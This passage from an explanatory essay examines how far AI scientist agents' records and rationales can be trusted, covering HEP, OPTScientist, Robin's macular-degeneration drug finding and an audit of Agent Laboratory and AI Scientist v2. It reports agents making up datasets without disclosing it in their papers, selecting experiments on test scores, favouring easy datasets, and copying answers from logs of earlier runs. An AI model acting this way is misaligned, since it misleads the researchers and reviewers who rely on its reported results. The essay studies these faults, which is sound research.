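The diagnosis helped the system find good designs sooner, but random choice had almost caught up after ten designs. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a tiny Qwen model of half a billion parameters, the advantage over random choice was nearly the same, at 0.036 after three designs and 0.034 after five. This suggests that most of the advantage came from the fixed rules and that the model's reasoning about the final choice added little. These results don't carry over to a freer version of CellScientist, because there the language model writes the code and proposes the diagnosis itself.

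The record can also be the program that the system runs. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) use agents to invent optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. A Theorist agent suggests ideas in prose, and a Designer agent writes them as short programs in a restricted language. A compiler rejects invalid programs and turns the rest into working code, so editing a line of the program changes how the network trains.

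The best optimiser Li and colleagues found slightly outperformed Muon, a strong existing one, with a prediction error of 0.798 bits per byte against 0.803. The optimiser's program specifies exactly what it does, but they don't yet have a theoretical explanation for its advantage. The Theorist's prose might explain why the Designer tried a particular combination, or the Designer might have arrived at it without that advice.

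### Numbers that bind and reasons that don't

These systems all produce records that look systematic, but they enforce different parts of them:

| System | What the record controls | What the language model can still decide or rationalise |
|---|---|---|
| HEP | When a hypothesis can receive a verdict or be refined | Its probability, the certification of evidence, the reasons for both, and the next test |
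| Belief revision contracts | Whether the official leading hypothesis can change | The arguments in messages and each agent's private reasoning |
| Two-agent search weights | Nothing strictly, because the weights are part of a prompt | The weights and how far to follow them |
| Model Discovery Agent | The weight of each equation and the next experiment | Which equations and parameter ranges to propose |
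| FGSS-BO | Changes to support scores after tests, and which tests qualify | The hypotheses and their starting scores |
| CellScientist (controlled version) | Which edits are available | Which of the two edits to make, and why |
| OPTScientist | The algorithm that runs | The ideas and criticisms behind it |

Even when a number controls the next step, the reason given for that number may be a rationalisation. HEP requires a written rationale for every probability, but the registry checks only the probability against its thresholds. The Jahn–Teller hypothesis would still be refuted if the rationale for 0.14 were deleted. The rationale could influence the agent later if it rereads the entry, but it may not have influenced the choice of 0.14.

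HEP makes this easier to test, because it links each change in probability to one piece of evidence. A tester could return the agent to the moment before the update, reverse the result the agent cited, and ask several times for a new probability. If the agent still answered about 0.14, the cited result probably wasn't the reason for the update. If the probability rose, the result mattered, although the agent might have given it too much or too little weight.

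Computing the probability would remove the agent's discretion over that weight, but it requires a hypothesis that predicts how likely each result is. An equation for the speed of a reaction can do this once the program has a model of the measurement error, but a claim like "Jahn–Teller compatibility determines the arrangement of the metals" must first be turned into a model with definite predictions. Until then, someone has to judge how strongly a result counts against the claim, and in HEP the agent that proposed the hypothesis makes that judgement.

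## If a hypothesis is tested afterwards, does its history matter?

A laboratory can test a copper catalyst without knowing why an agent proposed it. If the catalyst stays active for 500 hours, that result holds whether the agent picked copper for its chemistry or for its place in a list. One could therefore argue that scientists learn only about the agent by shuffling results and replaying runs, when they want to know about copper.

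### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is how others evaluate it. Karl Popper similarly held that a theory could come from anywhere and was scientific if an experiment could refute it. August Kekulé said that he found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence.

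*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) applies Reichenbach's distinction to AI. In one project, neural networks found patterns in the mathematics of knots, and mathematicians used these patterns to form conjectures and prove theorems. Once there was a proof, nobody needed to understand the networks' reasoning.

Human scientists don't reliably give faithful accounts either. In a 1963 talk, the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud, meaning that its standard form misrepresents how the researchers thought. It presents the observations first and the conclusions last, as if the researchers had gathered facts without expecting anything, when they had used a hypothesis to decide which facts to gather.

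People may not know their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

Mo accepts that human reasoning is opaque but thinks social pressure makes people's explanations more reliable. Scientists who give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, colleagues can question them, and institutions can punish misconduct. These pressures don't work on an agent, so Mo wants automatic records of its work to replace them.

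The contrast is slightly overstated, because the people who publish an agent's results still have reputations to lose. Agents are also easier to investigate in one respect, since a tester can rerun an agent without a document it read. Nobody could test whether Kekulé would have reached the structure of benzene without his dream.

### Robin's drug for macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looks for existing drugs that might treat a given disease. Two of its agents search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data. The preprint *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. *Nature* published the study in May 2026.

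Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. The top-ranked plan was to look for drugs that make cells in the retinal pigment epithelium swallow more debris, which is one way this layer supports the retina. After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 candidate drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs. The researchers tested the top five, and one worked, Y-27632, which inhibits an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

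Robin's prompt specifies that the name of each drug comes first, then a hypothesis, then the reasoning. As in MASTER, the written reasoning comes too late to influence which drug is named, although it could influence the later ranking.

The finding that the treated cells swallowed more than the untreated ones doesn't depend on the trace. It would hold even if every one of those reasons were a rationalisation, and a person who analysed the same data also found an increase.

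Other conclusions are less secure, but a faithful rationale wouldn't help with them:

- Finch's analysis put the increase from ripasudil at 7.5-fold, and the human analysis put it at 1.75-fold. The person also subtracted background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap. Resolving it would take the raw data and the code for both analyses.
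- Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but the researchers used it at five times the concentration. They say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation.
- Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, which are the retina's light-sensing cells. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because these were available. The result therefore concerns how many beads a laboratory cell line swallows.

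Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues say in their post *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025, updated 2026) that the *Nature* version adds validation in primary human cells. The treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery*, 2026).

The human check of Finch's work matters because Robin uses Finch to analyse the tests of its own hypotheses. Without that check, a laboratory that trusts the experimental result is also trusting Robin's reasoning about what the experiment showed. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that Finch scored 47.9% on benchmark tasks in biostatistics and 15.3% in bioinformatics.

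History also matters to the claim that Robin discovered something. Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, reports that critics pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed them for the dry form. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into the origin of Robin's proposal to use the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632. They found that Robin's literature search included a single paper showing that the drug helped retinal cells swallow material. That paper may have prompted the proposal, or the model may already have known about the drug. Rerunning the search without the paper would help to tell which, but the answer would affect only how much credit Robin deserves, not how well the drug works.

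### When does a result count as a test?

The argument for ignoring a hypothesis's history still relies on one historical fact, that the test came after the hypothesis. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr used the term HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known", to describe researchers presenting an explanation of their results as if they had predicted them. If an agent sees that copper outlasted zinc and then proposes that copper resists carbon deposits, the same result can't also test that idea. Fixing predictions in advance prevents this, and a dated log can show whether an agent did so.

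The number of attempts matters too. If a laboratory tests $m$ useless catalysts independently, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

The chance of at least one false positive is 5% if one catalyst is tested and 64% if 20 are. A reader who hears only about the successful catalyst can't tell which figure applies. A new experiment on that catalyst would settle whether it works, but the reader needs the history to know that the experiment is necessary.

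Even the number of compounds tested in the Robin study is unclear. The preprint describes five candidates in the first round, one of them a pair of compounds, and ten in the second, which makes 16 compounds, but its table of doses lists 21. Rodriques and colleagues say that the first round had ten candidates, which would account for all 21. The prompt for Finch recommended Dunnett's test, which corrects for comparing several drugs with one control, but only for the drugs included in the analysis. The discrepancy may not affect the case for ripasudil, but readers would need the right number to check.

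A hypothesis can be true without being evidence that an agent discovered it. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) put agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, each with about five rules to find. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts. A rule copied from an old log would be just as correct as one inferred from experiments, but it wouldn't show that the agent could find rules. Rowstron and Chadha isolated later runs from one another. They also report only each model's best of three runs in each world. This favours models with erratic results, but the researchers disclose it, so readers can allow for it.

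### Two AI scientists under examination

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four kinds of fault in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning task, plan and run experiments, and write a paper. The researchers invented a task so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to build programs that learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

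The first experiment tested whether the systems favour easy datasets. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, knowing only a meaningless name and a supposed best previous score for each. Easier datasets had higher scores. Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, although the order was random. Removing the scores barely changed this (79.6%). The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it saw the scores. The easiest fifth made up 47.1% of its choices with the scores and 18.0% without them.

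The second experiment looked for data leakage, in which a program learns from the data meant for testing it. Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest it had seen the answers. In 20 runs of each system they found no such leakage. (Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the study, says that they did, but the published results don't support this.)

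Several scores exceeded the limit, including three of 100%, because the systems had used only part of the data or made up their own. In another run, Agent Laboratory created a dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. It didn't disclose the substitution in the finished paper.

For the third experiment, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes, the other to strings with many colours. The researchers mislabelled selected test examples to make one measure or the other look worse, then checked whether the systems reported only the better one. The systems didn't do this, but the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected what they reported. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, even when it gave the worse score. When the colour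 measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it replaced both with measures of its own.

The fourth experiment found the most serious fault. Machine-learning researchers normally compare programs on validation data and save the test data for one final measurement, because picking the program with the best test score makes that score misleadingly high. In both systems, a language model judges which experiments to pursue or report, and it can see the test scores. Luo and colleagues gave it sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. A judge that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times.

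| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. Some of the change may reflect reasonable suspicion, since an experiment with excellent validation results and terrible test results looks broken. But the test scores influenced the choice, so the system would need new test data to measure the selected experiment fairly. Someone who reads only the finished paper may see one good score and not know about the four experiments that weren't selected.

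### What logs add for an auditor

Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each project from the paper alone, and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
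|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the papers alone were almost useless to the auditor. Adding the logs and code raised the share of faults it caught from 47.0% to 78.3%.

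In practice, most of the auditor's warnings could still be wrong. Suppose 10 papers in 100 have a certain fault. At these overall rates, the auditor would catch about eight of them and also flag 27 of the 90 sound papers. Its warnings would help an editor decide which papers to examine more closely, but they wouldn't justify rejecting the flagged papers.

The study may also overstate how well the method would work on real faults. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted them by hand. For leakage, they edited the logs to match the altered code, but real leakage might not appear in an agent's log. The auditor was a language model, so the figures don't show how much human reviewers would gain from the same material.

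The logs can help even if none of the agents' rationales are faithful. An auditor can detect selection by comparing the experiments in the log with those in the paper, and leakage by finding test examples in the training data. When Agent Laboratory made up a dataset, the code showed that it had done so, whether or not saving time was the real reason. Luo and colleagues didn't test the logs with the rationales removed, so the rationales may also have helped the auditor.

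They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system produces. According to Mo, no major journal yet requires authors to submit traces.

### Proposals that nobody has tested

Separating discovery from justification works best when checking is quick. *NOVA* (2026) contrasts formal mathematical proofs, which software can check almost perfectly, with new scientific hypotheses, which may take years or new instruments to test. Even where checks are quick, people can fall behind. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that mathematicians were still examining a 166-page result on the Navier–Stokes problem when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared. It rejects a division of labour in which AI makes discoveries and researchers justify them afterwards.

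Funders have to choose which hypotheses to support before they have been tested. Google DeepMind asks how national funding should treat an agent's top hypotheses for a whole field if testing them would be very expensive. Robin has already listed ten candidates for each of ten other diseases. Its third candidate for glaucoma is ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for that disease, although Robin had been told to propose novel candidates. A funder can spot that without a reasoning trace, and can also check whether a cited study exists and supports the proposal. These checks test correctness, so they work even if the stated reasons are not the ones that led the agent to its proposal.

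A high rank is harder to interpret. On average, 7.25 of the Robin judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the human experts' top ten. But the researchers had used expert comparisons to write the judge's prompt, so this agreement isn't independent support for the proposals. The experts also weren't very consistent. When they saw the same pair of hypotheses again, they made the same choice 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the judge and 50% expected by chance.

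Faithfulness matters when a funder relies on a system's track record. Suppose a system's last ten proposals succeeded, all for common diseases, and the next one is for a rare disease. If the system finds drugs by working through biological mechanisms, its success may carry over. If it picks drugs that papers often mention alongside the disease, it may do badly where there are few papers. Its rationales could describe a convincing mechanism in either case. To find out which method is in use, the funder would need experiments that alter what the system reads.

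### Can the process justify the result?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way current agents produce scientific knowledge can't justify that knowledge, and that this won't change until developers train models to reason properly. Taken literally, this is compatible with Reichenbach's distinction. It means that a chemist shouldn't accept an agent's answer just because the agent produced it, but the chemist can still justify the answer by testing it.

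This is sound advice for the agents tested. On the hardest kinds of task, such as identifying an unknown compound, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts. A process that is right half the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row, so a single answer from such a process needs checking, however good its reasoning looks.

But this evidence is about outcomes, and a newer agent could pass the same test. If it got 99% of similar problems right, a chemist could reasonably rely on its next answer even if its trace ignored evidence, much as people rely on a thermometer because its readings have been accurate. Ríos-García and colleagues tested only older models, so their results can't rule this out for current ones. Their general claim is too strong, because either a good record or good reasoning can justify trusting a process.

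They have a better argument about new problems, where an agent that ignores contrary evidence may stop succeeding. Zhang and Li's findings support this. When the researchers reversed the gene data, the agents often kept their familiar answers, so their success on familiar biology would have been a poor guide to how they would handle a surprising result.
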